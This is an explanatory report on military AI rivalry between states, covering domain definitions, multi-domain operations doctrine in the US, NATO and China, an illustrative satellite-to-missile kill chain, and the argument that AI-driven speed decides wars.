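# Military AI Rivalry Between States Across Land, Sea, Air, Space, Cyber and Information: Its Effects on Alliances and Strategy

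## Domains, AI advantage and the main rivals

Military AI rivalry is the competition between states to use artificial intelligence in their armed forces sooner or more effectively than their opponents. Soldiers and analysts already use AI to sort satellite images and intercepted signals, steer drones, suggest targets, plan supplies, and attack or defend computer networks. Governments also hope AI will link forces that used to fight mostly apart, so that a satellite, a ship and an artillery battery can work on one target within minutes. The doctrine for fighting this way, multi-domain operations (MDO), combines actions in several domains, and sometimes non-military actions such as sanctions, against one opponent.

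### What counts as a domain

NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, counts five domains in which forces operate: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. *AJP-3*, its doctrine for conducting operations, defines a domain as "a specified sphere of capabilities and activities". By this definition, a domain is more a kind of activity than a place. An aircraft carrier floats on the sea but serves the air domain, and the ground station that controls a satellite sits on land but serves the space domain. NATO uses a separate term, "environment", for the surroundings themselves.

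NATO treats information as an environment that runs through all the domains, rather than as a domain of its own, because almost any military action changes what people believe and decide. Bombing a target and hacking a database both do this, for example, but they already belong to the air and cyber domains.

Not every ally accepts NATO's list of five domains. The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Multi-Domain Multinational Understanding* (2022), a study led by Britain and NATO, lists the domains that 15 countries, the European Union and NATO use. Ten of the 17 lists match NATO's five. Austria, France and Switzerland add information, while Poland and Spain add a "cognitive" domain, the contest over how people perceive and think. In a reservation to *AJP-3.20*, NATO's cyberspace doctrine, the United States recommended four physical domains plus cyberspace, which it places inside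 the information environment. Some writers on NATO count information as a sixth domain, as in the Atlantic Council's *Expanding NATO's competitive mindset* (2023).

Classifying information as a domain can bring it funding and its own command. Kolga (2025), in *Rethinking NATO Defence to Include Information Domain*, wants NATO to recognise information and cognitive warfare as domains and to count spending on their defence towards the allies' 5% defence spending commitment. France plans for information alongside the other domains, but calls it a "field" and gives it no independent command.

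In *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, the Swiss officers Hofstetter and Jossen make the most careful argument against adding to the list of domains. They start from six existing tests, such as whether a domain needs its own capabilities and whether one side can gain control of it, and add a seventh. Splitting war into domains is useful only if it simplifies planning, so most of what planners must track should happen inside each domain. Land and air pass this test, but a cognitive domain fails it because deceiving an enemy is nearly always part of some action on land, at sea or in the air. They remain open to an information domain, which could include propaganda and counter-propaganda. They see domains as a way to help the officers who plan operations, while Kolga is concerned with what governments notice and fund, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

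### Three kinds of AI advantage

An "AI advantage" can mean a lead in models and chips, a lead in military adoption, or better results on the battlefield. A state with one of these may lack the others.

Models and chips are the easiest to count. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's AI power by the computing power it can run and the number of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) available to it. The models are counted in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and overall. The paper also proposes measuring independence by dividing the computing power a country controls by the total it uses. A country that controls 4 of the 10 units it uses would score 0.4. Clancy and Naugle call these measures notional and have not yet calculated them for real countries.

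They compare AI with air power, where a small fleet of modern fighters would do well against a larger fleet of much older ones. The comparison is only partly apt, because a fighter is a weapon when it leaves the factory, while a model still has to be adopted. Adoption means getting the model to the forces, connecting it to their data and persuading users to trust it. Battlefield results are a further step, and depend on whether a force with AI finds more targets, loses fewer people or holds more ground than it would have without it. These results are the hardest to establish, since nobody can fight the same battle again without the software. Black (2026) similarly argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

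The United States shows that a state can be stronger in one of the three than in another. Its companies build models that others want to learn from. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. Yet Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, write that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has said the department historically under-deployed AI. Ukraine, by contrast, trains no frontier models, but its forces have far more practice than American forces at fighting a large war with drones.

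American officials describe the adoption gap differently. In a January 2026 memo quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of a US "lead over our adversaries in integrating this technology". He and Michael can both be right if Hegseth was comparing the department with its rivals and Michael was comparing it with what it could have done. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* lists a 30-day "model parity" requirement among the memo's main demands. The requirement is meant to get new commercial models to the forces within about a month of release, and it would be unnecessary if adoption kept pace with invention.

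### Kill chains, stability and alliances

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In an example from NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, NATO forces spot a target that threatens their troops, a commercial satellite company supplies data in near real time, analysts confirm what the target is and track it, and the forces strike. AI could save the most time in the middle of that chain, where people now search images and compare reports.

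A kill web is a network in which any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. Ten sensors, each tied to one weapon, make ten kill chains. If each sensor can instead pass targets to any of ten weapons, there are up to a hundred chains, and losing one sensor still leaves up to ninety.

The security dilemma arises when one state's defensive preparations look to other states like preparations to attack. Those states arm in response, and everyone may end up less safe. For example, *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) finds that Russian military authors acknowledge the risk of an AI arms race but still regard military AI as essential, because falling behind would threaten Russia's security and sovereignty.

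Strategic stability means that no rival has a strong reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The term comes up most often in discussions about nuclear weapons. If AI helped one state find another's missiles and command posts quickly enough, that state might hope to destroy them before its opponent could fire, and the opponent might feel pressure to fire early.

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. Compatible radios and data formats are part of it, but the Multinational Capability Development Campaign also calls for integrating doctrine and training.

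Allies fear both entrapment, which is being dragged into a partner's war, and abandonment, which is being left alone in their own. Steps that ease one fear often worsen the other, because close ties make it harder for a partner to desert a country but also harder for that country to stay out of the partner's quarrels.

### The rivals and what they want

The United States openly seeks dominance in military AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, titled its January strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Hegseth's stated aim is an "AI-first" force in every domain. The strategy sets up seven projects for fighting, intelligence and office work, including Swarm Forge, Agent Network and GenAI.mil, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. In October Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets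 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that the officials in charge had set deadlines for firming up the plan. Supervision has grown more slowly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

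China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has published no separate strategy for military AI, so outsiders rely heavily on what Chinese officers and scholars write. Puranen and Kukkola read a decade of that literature. The Chinese writers describe a move from "informatised" to "intelligentised" war. Informatised war depends on sensors, networks and precision weapons, and aims to paralyse an opponent by striking the critical points of its network, such as radars and command posts, without having to destroy its whole army. In intelligentised war, AI would have the central role, making sense of the flood of battlefield data, offering commanders a choice of plans and running growing numbers of unmanned weapons. Many of these writers also describe a contest to influence how the opponent thinks, directed mainly at its top decision-makers but also at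 its public.

China's military planning focuses mainly on Taiwan and the South China Sea. China has publicly displayed autonomous drones and robot dogs, but experts interviewed for Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) said that outsiders still cannot tell how advanced its military AI is. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026).

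Russia is looking for a cheaper way to offset richer opponents. Vladimir Putin said in 2020 that military AI was a priority for countering American and NATO advantages. The Russian writing that Puranen and Kukkola examined presents AI as a way to cancel out an opponent's strength at relatively small cost. Some authors suggest that it might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, though this range reflects their hopes more than the performance of any weapon. The same authors are more cautious about autonomous combat robots, which they expect to take 10 to 15 years to develop. Russian thinkers also emphasize information superiority, which to them means both knowing more than the enemy and manipulating what the enemy knows. They want technology that does not depend on foreigners. The invasion of Ukraine has, at least for now, turned Russian attention back to winning a large conventional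 war.

NATO's European members want AI to help them deter Russia and to keep their forces able to fight beside American ones. Cannon (2024) writes in *The Alliance's Transition to Multi-Domain Operations* that multi-domain operations (MDO) began as a response to Russian anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of long-range missiles, air defences and jamming to keep an opponent out of a region. Many allies start from a low base because their land, sea and air forces still work largely apart. Britain also wants to lead in the responsible development of defence AI. In 2024 it commissioned the study behind RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, which recommends wider military use of AI together with efforts to keep the technology from terrorists and hostile states. Buying American systems makes it easier for Europeans to work with US forces, but leaves them exposed if Washington cuts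 off access.

US allies in the Indo-Pacific have similar reasons, with China and North Korea in place of Russia. Japan and South Korea have shrinking pools of recruits and hope that AI and unmanned systems will make up for some of the shortfall. Japan's defence ministry adopted its first AI policy in 2024 partly for this reason. Australia has small forces and vast seas to watch, and it works with Britain and the United States on AI and autonomous systems through AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership. These allies also want to stay connected to US forces. South Korea contributed to the 2022 study of multi-domain terms and Japan took part as an observer, though neither belongs to NATO.

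Middle powers often have rivalries of their own. India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and wants better surveillance of those borders and weapons it can build at home. Pakistan relies heavily on Chinese equipment to offset India's larger forces. India and Pakistan fought a four-day conflict in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. Who leads in frontier models matters less to them than what they can buy, adapt and use against each other.

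### Three disputes

Analysts disagree about whether AI-linked forces are decisive. Some expect the side that finds and strikes targets faster to win before its opponent can recover. Others think jammed networks, poor data and slow organisations will cancel most of the gain, as they have with earlier technologies.

Analysts also disagree about whether the rivalry makes war more likely. Pessimists point to the security dilemma and to crises that could unfold faster than leaders can think. Optimists argue that better information makes surprise harder and gives leaders fewer reasons to panic.

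The effect on alliances is also disputed. Shared networks could bind allies together and let small countries contribute more. They could also make allies dependent on the United States for models and data, which would increase fears of entrapment and abandonment.

Much of the second and third disputes depends on the first. If AI-linked forces do decide wars, a state that sees itself falling behind has more reason to strike early, and an ally outside the network has more to fear. If they give only a modest edge, both dangers shrink, although leaders who wrongly believe the edge is decisive could still act on that belief.

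## Multi-domain operations in doctrine

The US Army developed multi-domain operations because it feared reaching the next large war too late. Most American soldiers are based in the United States and would have to cross an ocean to fight Russia or China. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States spent months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia and Iraq did little to stop it, but Army planners expected Russia or China to try to stop a similar buildup.

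### The problem of stand-off

The doctrine's founding text is *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028*, which the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) released in December 2018. The command uses "stand-off" to mean the separation that Russia and China try to create between American forces and the fight. Long-range missiles would threaten ports, airfields and headquarters, air defences would keep aircraft away, and jamming would cut units off from one another. Russia and China would hope to reach their goals within days, before the United States could respond. Stand-off can also be political. Disinformation, economic pressure and military threats can divide allies in peacetime, so that governments are slower to recognise an attack and agree on a response.

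TRADOC argues that American forces had not kept up and still expected to control the air and sea first, wear the enemy down with strikes, and then send in the army. That sequence cannot begin if missiles and air defences keep ships and aircraft at a distance.

*European Allies in US Multi-Domain Operations* (Watling and Roper, 2019) cites two events in 2014 that made the problem clear. Russia seized Crimea in March before an adequate outside force could have arrived. In July, near Zelenopillya in eastern Ukraine, Russian troops used drones and electronic warfare equipment to find a Ukrainian formation, blocked its communications and navigation, and destroyed it with artillery in under five minutes.

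US officers told Watling and Roper that a field army needed 140 days to build up in Europe. The new concept aimed to cut this to 21 days. Russia, by their account, planned to finish a land grab within 30. Even 21 days might be too long. Bryan Clark writes in Calcagno's *Taking Multi-domain Operations from Theory to Practice* (2026), a collection from an Italian research institute, that several wargames suggested Russian troops could overrun the Baltic states in a few days. Some forces therefore have to be in place before a war starts.

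Distances are greater in the Pacific. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China. The department expects that such strikes, in large enough numbers, could seriously disrupt the US presence around a conflict in the region.

### From AirLand Battle to multi-domain operations

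The Army published its AirLand Battle doctrine in 1982 to counter the massed Soviet tanks facing Western Europe. Its central insight, according to Watling and Roper, was that reaction time as well as distance separates an army's front line from its higher headquarters. Aircraft, artillery and special forces would strike Soviet command posts and supplies far behind the front. Orders would then reach the forward brigades late, and American troops could beat those brigades one at a time. The United States fought Iraq this way in 1991. According to TRADOC, Russia and China then spent about 25 years building the means to "fracture" the doctrine.

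The Navy and Air Force responded first, with a 2011 concept called Air-Sea Battle for fighting through missiles and air defences. The Army followed in 2017 with Multi-Domain Battle. In Clark's account, small drones launched from new helicopters would find enemy air defences, jam their radars and act as decoys, while long-range missiles destroyed the defences. Fast aircraft would then carry assault teams close to the weakened enemy artillery to open the way for the main force. The Army has since cancelled some of the aircraft and vehicles in this plan.

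Army leaders also worried that precision weapons would make traditional ground manoeuvre obsolete, and they hoped that land-based missiles would give soldiers a part in a largely maritime war with China. The Russian and Chinese threat is real, but these concerns about the Army's own future help explain why it did more than the other services to develop the idea.

The U.S. Army renamed "Multi-Domain Battle" to "Multi-Domain Operations" in 2018, mainly because much of its work against Russia and China would take place below the threshold of war, according to Army Times' *The Army's updated warfighting concept will drive its formations, planning and experimentation* (2018). The concept became official Army doctrine in October 2022 (Easley, *Army Publishes New Doctrine for Multi-Domain Operations*, 2022). The Joint Staff and Air Force adopted a related idea, Joint All-Domain Operations, in 2021.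 The Navy preferred its own concept, which spreads ships out to make them harder to target while letting them concentrate their fire.

### Five stages and three tenets

TRADOC's concept begins with peacetime competition, in which Army units train with allies, counter disinformation, study the other side's forces and stock supplies where they might have to fight. They try to deter war while preparing to enter one quickly.

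If deterrence fails, American forces penetrate the enemy's defences. Troops already in the region contest the attack at once, and long-range weapons hit the enemy's long-range missiles and surveillance. Reinforcements can then start to move in. The next stage is to "dis-integrate" the defences, TRADOC's term for breaking up a system so that its parts no longer work together. For example, an air defence battery that has lost its radar and its link to headquarters may still have all its missiles but will struggle to use them.

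Ground forces exploit the openings to isolate and defeat enemy units and take their objectives. Finally, both sides return to competition, during which American forces hold key ground, rebuild their own and their partners' strength, and try to deter another war. The planned outcome is a better position in a continuing rivalry. This limited aim suits a war against a nuclear power.

Three tenets apply at every stage. Calibrated force posture is the right mix of forces near the likely fight and forces that can reach it from far away. Multi-domain formations are units that can use capabilities from several domains and keep operating under attack, even when the enemy has partly cut them off. Convergence means rapidly and continuously combining capabilities from all domains, the electromagnetic spectrum and the information environment against the enemy.

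TRADOC sees two advantages in convergence. Attacks from different domains can strengthen each other, and a commander with several ways to attack can switch when one fails. Suppose a drone flies towards an air defence battery. The crew can let the drone through or turn on the radar to shoot it down, but the radar signal would reveal the battery's position to a rocket launcher. TRADOC calls this sequence "stimulate, see, and strike", and it works only if the rockets arrive before the battery moves.

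AI was a minor part of the original concept. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, listed it in the foreword among the technologies changing war, but TRADOC's definitions of the tenets do not mention it. The concept leaves room for AI by calling for "continuous" combination of domains. TRADOC wrote that American forces combined domains only in episodes, with each service contributing its own solution. Doing so continuously means sorting far more data than staffs can handle by hand. TRADOC also relied on mission command, in which leaders set the aim and local units choose how to reach it, so that units could keep acting when communications failed.

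### The Multi-Domain Task Forces

The Army created Multi-Domain Task Forces to test the doctrine and open the way for the rest of its forces. A standard task force has four main battalions: one for intelligence, cyber, space and electronic warfare, one for long-range missiles, one for air defence and one for support. By late 2026 the Army had activated four of the five task forces it originally planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Multi-Domain Task Force* (2026).

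| Task force | Headquarters | Main region | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Pacific | Active since 2020; part of Multi-Domain Command-Pacific |
| 2nd | Wiesbaden, Germany | Europe and Africa | Active since 2021; part of Multi-Domain Command Europe |
| 3rd | Schofield Barracks, Hawaii | Pacific | Active since 2022 |
| 4th | Fort Carson, Colorado | Indo-Pacific | Active since October 8, 2026 |
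| 5th | Fort Bragg, North Carolina (planned) | To be decided | Full operation planned for fiscal 2028 |

Their missiles have very different ranges. The Typhon launcher fires two Navy weapons, the SM-6 and the Tomahawk cruise missile. HIMARS is a shorter-range rocket launcher. The Army is also developing Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile that could hit targets more than 2,000 nautical miles away.

In 2026 the Army began folding the task forces into larger commands. In June it combined the 1st task force with the 7th Infantry Division, whose two brigades of eight-wheeled Stryker vehicles can move and protect the task force's specialists. The new command has about 12,000 soldiers, according to DefenseScoop's *Army activates new command focused on maneuverable, multidomain Pacific operations* (2026).

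In Europe, by contrast, the United States is pulling back. After Washington decided in May 2026 to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, it reportedly cancelled the planned deployment of a long-range missile battalion there. The Army also reportedly plans to send some of the 2nd task force's soldiers to South Korea, though the Pentagon has not confirmed this. If both reports are right, the task force closest to Russia will have neither its missiles nor much of its intelligence and electronic warfare staff nearby, which is hard to reconcile with calibrated force posture. How the Army sees the task forces' role is also less clear than their growth suggests. The Army's new guidance on large operations, *How the Army Fights*, published in October, discusses that role only in a hypothetical example, according to the Congressional Research Service.

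### JADC2 and its narrower goals

A task force can use another service's satellite or aircraft only if it can receive their data. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to share such data across the services. It began in 2019, and the Pentagon renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) in 2023 to reflect the inclusion of allies' data.

Analysts in operations centres routinely read data from several screens and type it into another system, often because the sources use different formats or levels of secrecy. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, calls this "swivel chair" work in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). The work is slow, and AI tools cannot sort data held in separate systems.

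The Pentagon's first slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. With 100 kinds of sensor and 100 kinds of weapon, there would be 10,000 pairs to connect and test, many of them useless and some involving equipment decades old. Clark writes that the Pentagon has since concentrated on the kill chains regional commanders need for their most important problems. A commander guarding a strait, for example, might need only a dozen kill chains. The services have improved these connections from the bottom up through experiments, but GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework for measuring overall progress.

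The Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 for its joint command software programme, up from about $240 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond 'fragmented'* (2026). More than $1.5 billion of this would widen access to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines thousands of data streams and uses AI to help staffs work through them. The Pentagon made Maven a formal, continuing programme in March 2026. Officials want to replace "fragmented deployments" with common tools for all domains. This partly revives the broad ambition, but the emphasis is on getting headquarters to share data and software, which is easier than connecting every sensor to every weapon.

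### NATO's version and its members' versions

NATO defines MDO as "the orchestration of military activities, across all domains and environments", in step with non-military activities, to deliver "converging effects at the speed of relevance". This is broader than the US Army's concept because it also covers the work of diplomats, civilian agencies and companies, which NATO can coordinate with but not command. In Calcagno's collection, Karolina Muti attributes the definition's vagueness partly to the need for wording that every ally could accept. The vagueness also leaves each country room for its own version.

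Britain's 2020 version, Multi-Domain Integration, most emphasizes work between ministries and with other parts of government. Muti sees it as the version that most clearly influenced NATO's. France's 2021 version is called *multimilieux et multichamps*, roughly "multi-environment and multi-field". The fields include information and the electromagnetic spectrum.

Italy's 2022 version of multi-domain operations has the most elaborate structure, in which planners consider the five domains, three dimensions (physical, virtual and cognitive) and two realms (military and civilian). The Italian general staff wants to confront an opponent with several dilemmas at once, faster than the opponent can make decisions. The army has started with something smaller, a "tactical bubble" that protects a unit's networks and radio signals and links its sensors to its weapons.

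These differences affect planning and training more than the choice of equipment. Muti finds that allies broadly agree on the technology they need and on the goal of deciding faster than an opponent, but agree less on doctrine, procedures and organisation. Germany's defence planners expect their forces to take a generation to become fully capable of multi-domain operations.

### China's multi-domain precision warfare

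China's equivalent is multi-domain precision warfare, which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, introduced in 2021. Most English-language accounts of it draw on the Pentagon's annual reports. C4ISRNet's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) quotes the Pentagon as saying the PLA would use big data and AI to help find "key vulnerabilities in an adversary's operational system" and then launch precision strikes against them. An operational system here means everything that lets a force fight together, including its sensors, networks, headquarters and supplies. For an American carrier group, the weak point might be the aircraft that refuel its fighters or the satellite link that carries its targeting data.

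This way of thinking predates JADC2. *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, traces it to the early 1990s, when Chinese strategists concluded that linking forces under integrated command mattered as much as better aircraft or weapons. Chinese writers came to describe war as a contest between whole systems. China calls this "systems confrontation", according to the US Army study summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Report*, and multi-domain precision warfare is the concept meant to put it into practice.

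How much of the PLA's multi-domain system works is uncertain. Exovera's *PLA Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) finds that the PLA has made progress in combining data from several domains into one live picture. The PLA is building mesh networks, in which many radios can relay data for one another, to provide something like JADC2. The Department of War says that PLA exercises in 2024 practised strikes on sea and land targets and on US forces in the Pacific. But RAND warned in an older study that many of the capabilities in China's writing on system warfare were aspirations and that the PLA had not yet fielded some of the parts.

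At their core, the American and Chinese concepts both rely on networked sensors and precise weapons, and both call for attacking the connections that hold an opponent's forces together. Task & Purpose quoted Major General Bernard Harrington, who leads the new US command in the Pacific, listing targets that would also fit the Chinese concept: "Every radar that emits, every node that transmits, every headquarters that commands."

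The US and Chinese concepts differ in use because of geography. China expects to fight near its own coast, where it has many bases and can try to keep out American forces, which have to travel a long way and fight their way in. The US Army's intelligence staff, quoted in SOFREP's *Army Identifies China’s Emerging Precision Attack Strategy*, says that the long-range strikes central to multi-domain precision warfare strengthen China's A2/AD. The US concept also appears to give much more attention to peacetime competition and to what follows a war, though the Pentagon's short summaries of the Chinese concept allow only a limited comparison.

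Osborn (2023) argues in *China’s New Multi-Domain Precision Warfare Operational Concept Completely Mirrors US Strategy* that the Chinese concept closely resembles the American one. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, leaves open whether it is a version of the US effort or a countermeasure to it, and it may well be both. The Chinese concept's roots in the 1990s suggest that it was not simply copied, and American officials may make it sound more familiar than it is by describing it in their own vocabulary.

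### One kill chain from satellite to missile

A strike on a ship shows how these ideas would work in practice. Suppose a Chinese destroyer is moving at 20 knots north of the Philippines during a war, and an American launcher with anti-ship missiles is on an island 200 nautical miles away. The speeds and delays are illustrative, but the launcher is plausible. During an exercise in April 2026, US soldiers and marines landed rocket and anti-ship launchers on Calayan, an island in that area (Koester 2026, *Exercises put Army’s newest multi-domain formation to the test*).

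The chain starts when a radar satellite records an image of dozens of ships at sea. AI software trained on earlier images picks out the few that look like warships, so an analyst does not have to inspect them all. The destroyer's captain can make this harder by sailing close to merchant ships or using decoys. China could also jam the satellite or attack the ground station that receives its data. It has plenty of reason to study such methods, since it would hunt American ships in much the same way. SpaceNews reports that China had more than 360 surveillance satellites by 2024.

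Next, analysts have to identify the ship. Data fusion software compares the image with intercepted radar signals, the identity signals that civilian ships broadcast, and earlier sightings. If a naval radar is transmitting from the same spot as a large ship in the image, the match is probably correct. But the destroyer can switch off its radar, and hackers or false transmissions can corrupt the data. A wrong match could lead to a missile strike on a merchant ship.

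The destroyer keeps moving while the staff identifies it and chooses a weapon. If that takes 30 minutes, and a missile flying at 480 knots needs another 25 to arrive, the ship could by then be up to 18 nautical miles from where the satellite saw it, somewhere in a circle of about 1,060 square nautical miles. If AI cuts the staff's 30 minutes to 5, the circle shrinks to about 310 square nautical miles. That is a large gain, but 25 of the remaining 30 minutes are flight time, which better software at headquarters cannot shorten. A drone that follows the ship and sends the missile new positions would help more, provided the destroyer does not shoot it down or jam its signal.

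AI can next help choose a weapon by comparing the launchers in range, the missiles each has left and the ship's likely defences. It gives a short list to the commander, who decides whether to fire. An enemy can disrupt this step by striking the headquarters, or by cutting its communications so that the order never reaches the island. The doctrine's remedy is mission command, under which a launcher crew that already knows the commander's aim, and has permission to act on it, may be able to fire without a fresh order.

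After the crew fires, the missile uses its own sensor to find the destroyer in the last part of its flight. The destroyer can shoot at the missile, jam its sensor or lure it away with decoys. Chinese forces can also attack the launcher, which has to move quickly because firing gives away its position.

Finally, a satellite or drone checks the ship for damage. AI can compare images from before and after the strike, but smoke may hide a ship that can still fight, and its crew may try to make the damage look worse. The Americans will leave a dangerous ship afloat if the software overestimates the damage, or waste scarce missiles on a wreck if it underestimates it.

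A chain like this is fragile even when each step is reliable. If each of its six steps works nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 53 times in 100 (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Adding an equally reliable backup for every step would raise each step's success rate to 99 in 100 and the chain's to about 94 in 100. A kill web is attractive because it provides such backups, but they help this much only if they fail independently. If two sensors send their data through the same relay satellite, one jammer can cut off both.

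## The case that linking forces with AI is decisive

People who expect AI-linked forces to decide wars argue mainly from speed. GovCIO Media quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." They reason that a side that finds targets, plans and strikes much faster than its opponent could act again before the opponent had responded to its last move.

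### Who makes the case

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 orders the Department of War to act on this belief. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to treat the pace of learning and adoption as "decisive variables". The department's AI office must report monthly on how quickly its main projects get tools into use. Officials who refuse its requests for data have seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, aims to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for everything from campaign planning to the kill chain. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

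Hegseth also wants to remove rules on testing, certification and contracting that delay new tools. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend. Accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed makes sense if the slower side loses the war, but it is much harder to defend if speed gives only a modest advantage.

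Advocates of AI-assisted staffs apply the argument to headquarters. Military staffs still divide their work much as Napoleon's did, with separate sections for intelligence, operations, supply and so on. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this structure is too slow and too easy to destroy. It compares three alternatives. A Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but gives each an AI agent. In a Relational Staff, teams of agents draw up competing plans and the commander chooses among them. An Adaptive Staff runs its planning and operations agents in a loop that keeps revising the plan as events unfold.

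The Adaptive Staff scored best against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a strike campaign and a landing. Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that "tempo beats mass", meaning that a small, fast staff can make up for a lack of numbers. Experienced officers helped develop the designs in workshops, but the scores came from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The result is therefore better evidence of what language models rate as plausible than of how such a staff would fight. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

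Chinese theorists reached a similar argument, starting from networks and precision weapons. *China military watch*, from the Australian research institute ASPI, describes an article on "informatised" war in which a writer named Tang divides combat into detection, judgement, decision and action. Tang writes that the side that completes this cycle faster deprives the enemy of time to react. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the whole cycle. The Washington Times (2019) quoted Li Minghai of China's National Defense University as writing that a force with "algorithm superiority" would predict quickly and accurately how a battle would develop. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, finds that participants in the Chinese debate assume officers and AI will make decisions together, each compensating for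 the other's weaknesses.

Chinese strategists also have a motive that American officials lack. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that they see AI as a chance to "leapfrog" stronger rivals. It adds that their writings are not authoritative, so they are better evidence of what Chinese officers discuss than of what the PLA has decided.

### The argument in four steps

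The argument starts from the claim that AI can combine data that people cannot process in time, and the empirical evidence for this is good. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images (*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that staffs used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the Maven software drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

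The second step in the argument, also an empirical claim, is that faster data processing shortens the kill chain. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, while the original cell had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, but the saving is so large that the corps could need many more people in combat and still use far fewer than the original cell.

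US Air Force experiments in 2025 tested AI tools for planning attacks, the stage after finding a target. In the second experiment, the tools wrote 10 plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, making the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI plans would have failed for subtle reasons, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools did better in the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that they produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tools' plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were workable. The 97% figure covers only the best tools, and the organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand because the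 simulation could not fully include them.

Plans that AI produces quickly still need checking. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which an AI system proposed a plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed only after half an hour, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." The system ran on GPT-4o, a model far weaker than those available in late 2026. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but players might check its plans less.

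AI may save more time in slower routines, such as planning air missions. American planners normally take 72 hours to prepare a day's missions, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI could shorten this. It found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

The third step is that a shorter chain lets one side present the other with several problems at once, which is the convergence US Army doctrine calls for. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversees the Air Force experiments, gives the example of a bomber that could attack along several routes, each needing different refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming. Software can work out every route and keep the unused ones ready.

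This step rests partly on evidence and partly on an assumption about supplies. A staff that cuts its planning time from 20 minutes to one minute per plan can finish 60 plans an hour instead of three. But if the force has only 12 missiles ready, it can carry out at most 12 of those plans, though the extra ones still give the commander better choices.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, that the slower side's decisions arrive too late to matter. Suppose a defender needs an hour to notice a new line of attack and move its air defences. If the attacker changes direction every three hours, the defences are in the right place for two hours out of three. If the attacker changes direction every 45 minutes, the defences are always late, and the defender could lose even with excellent weapons and brave crews.

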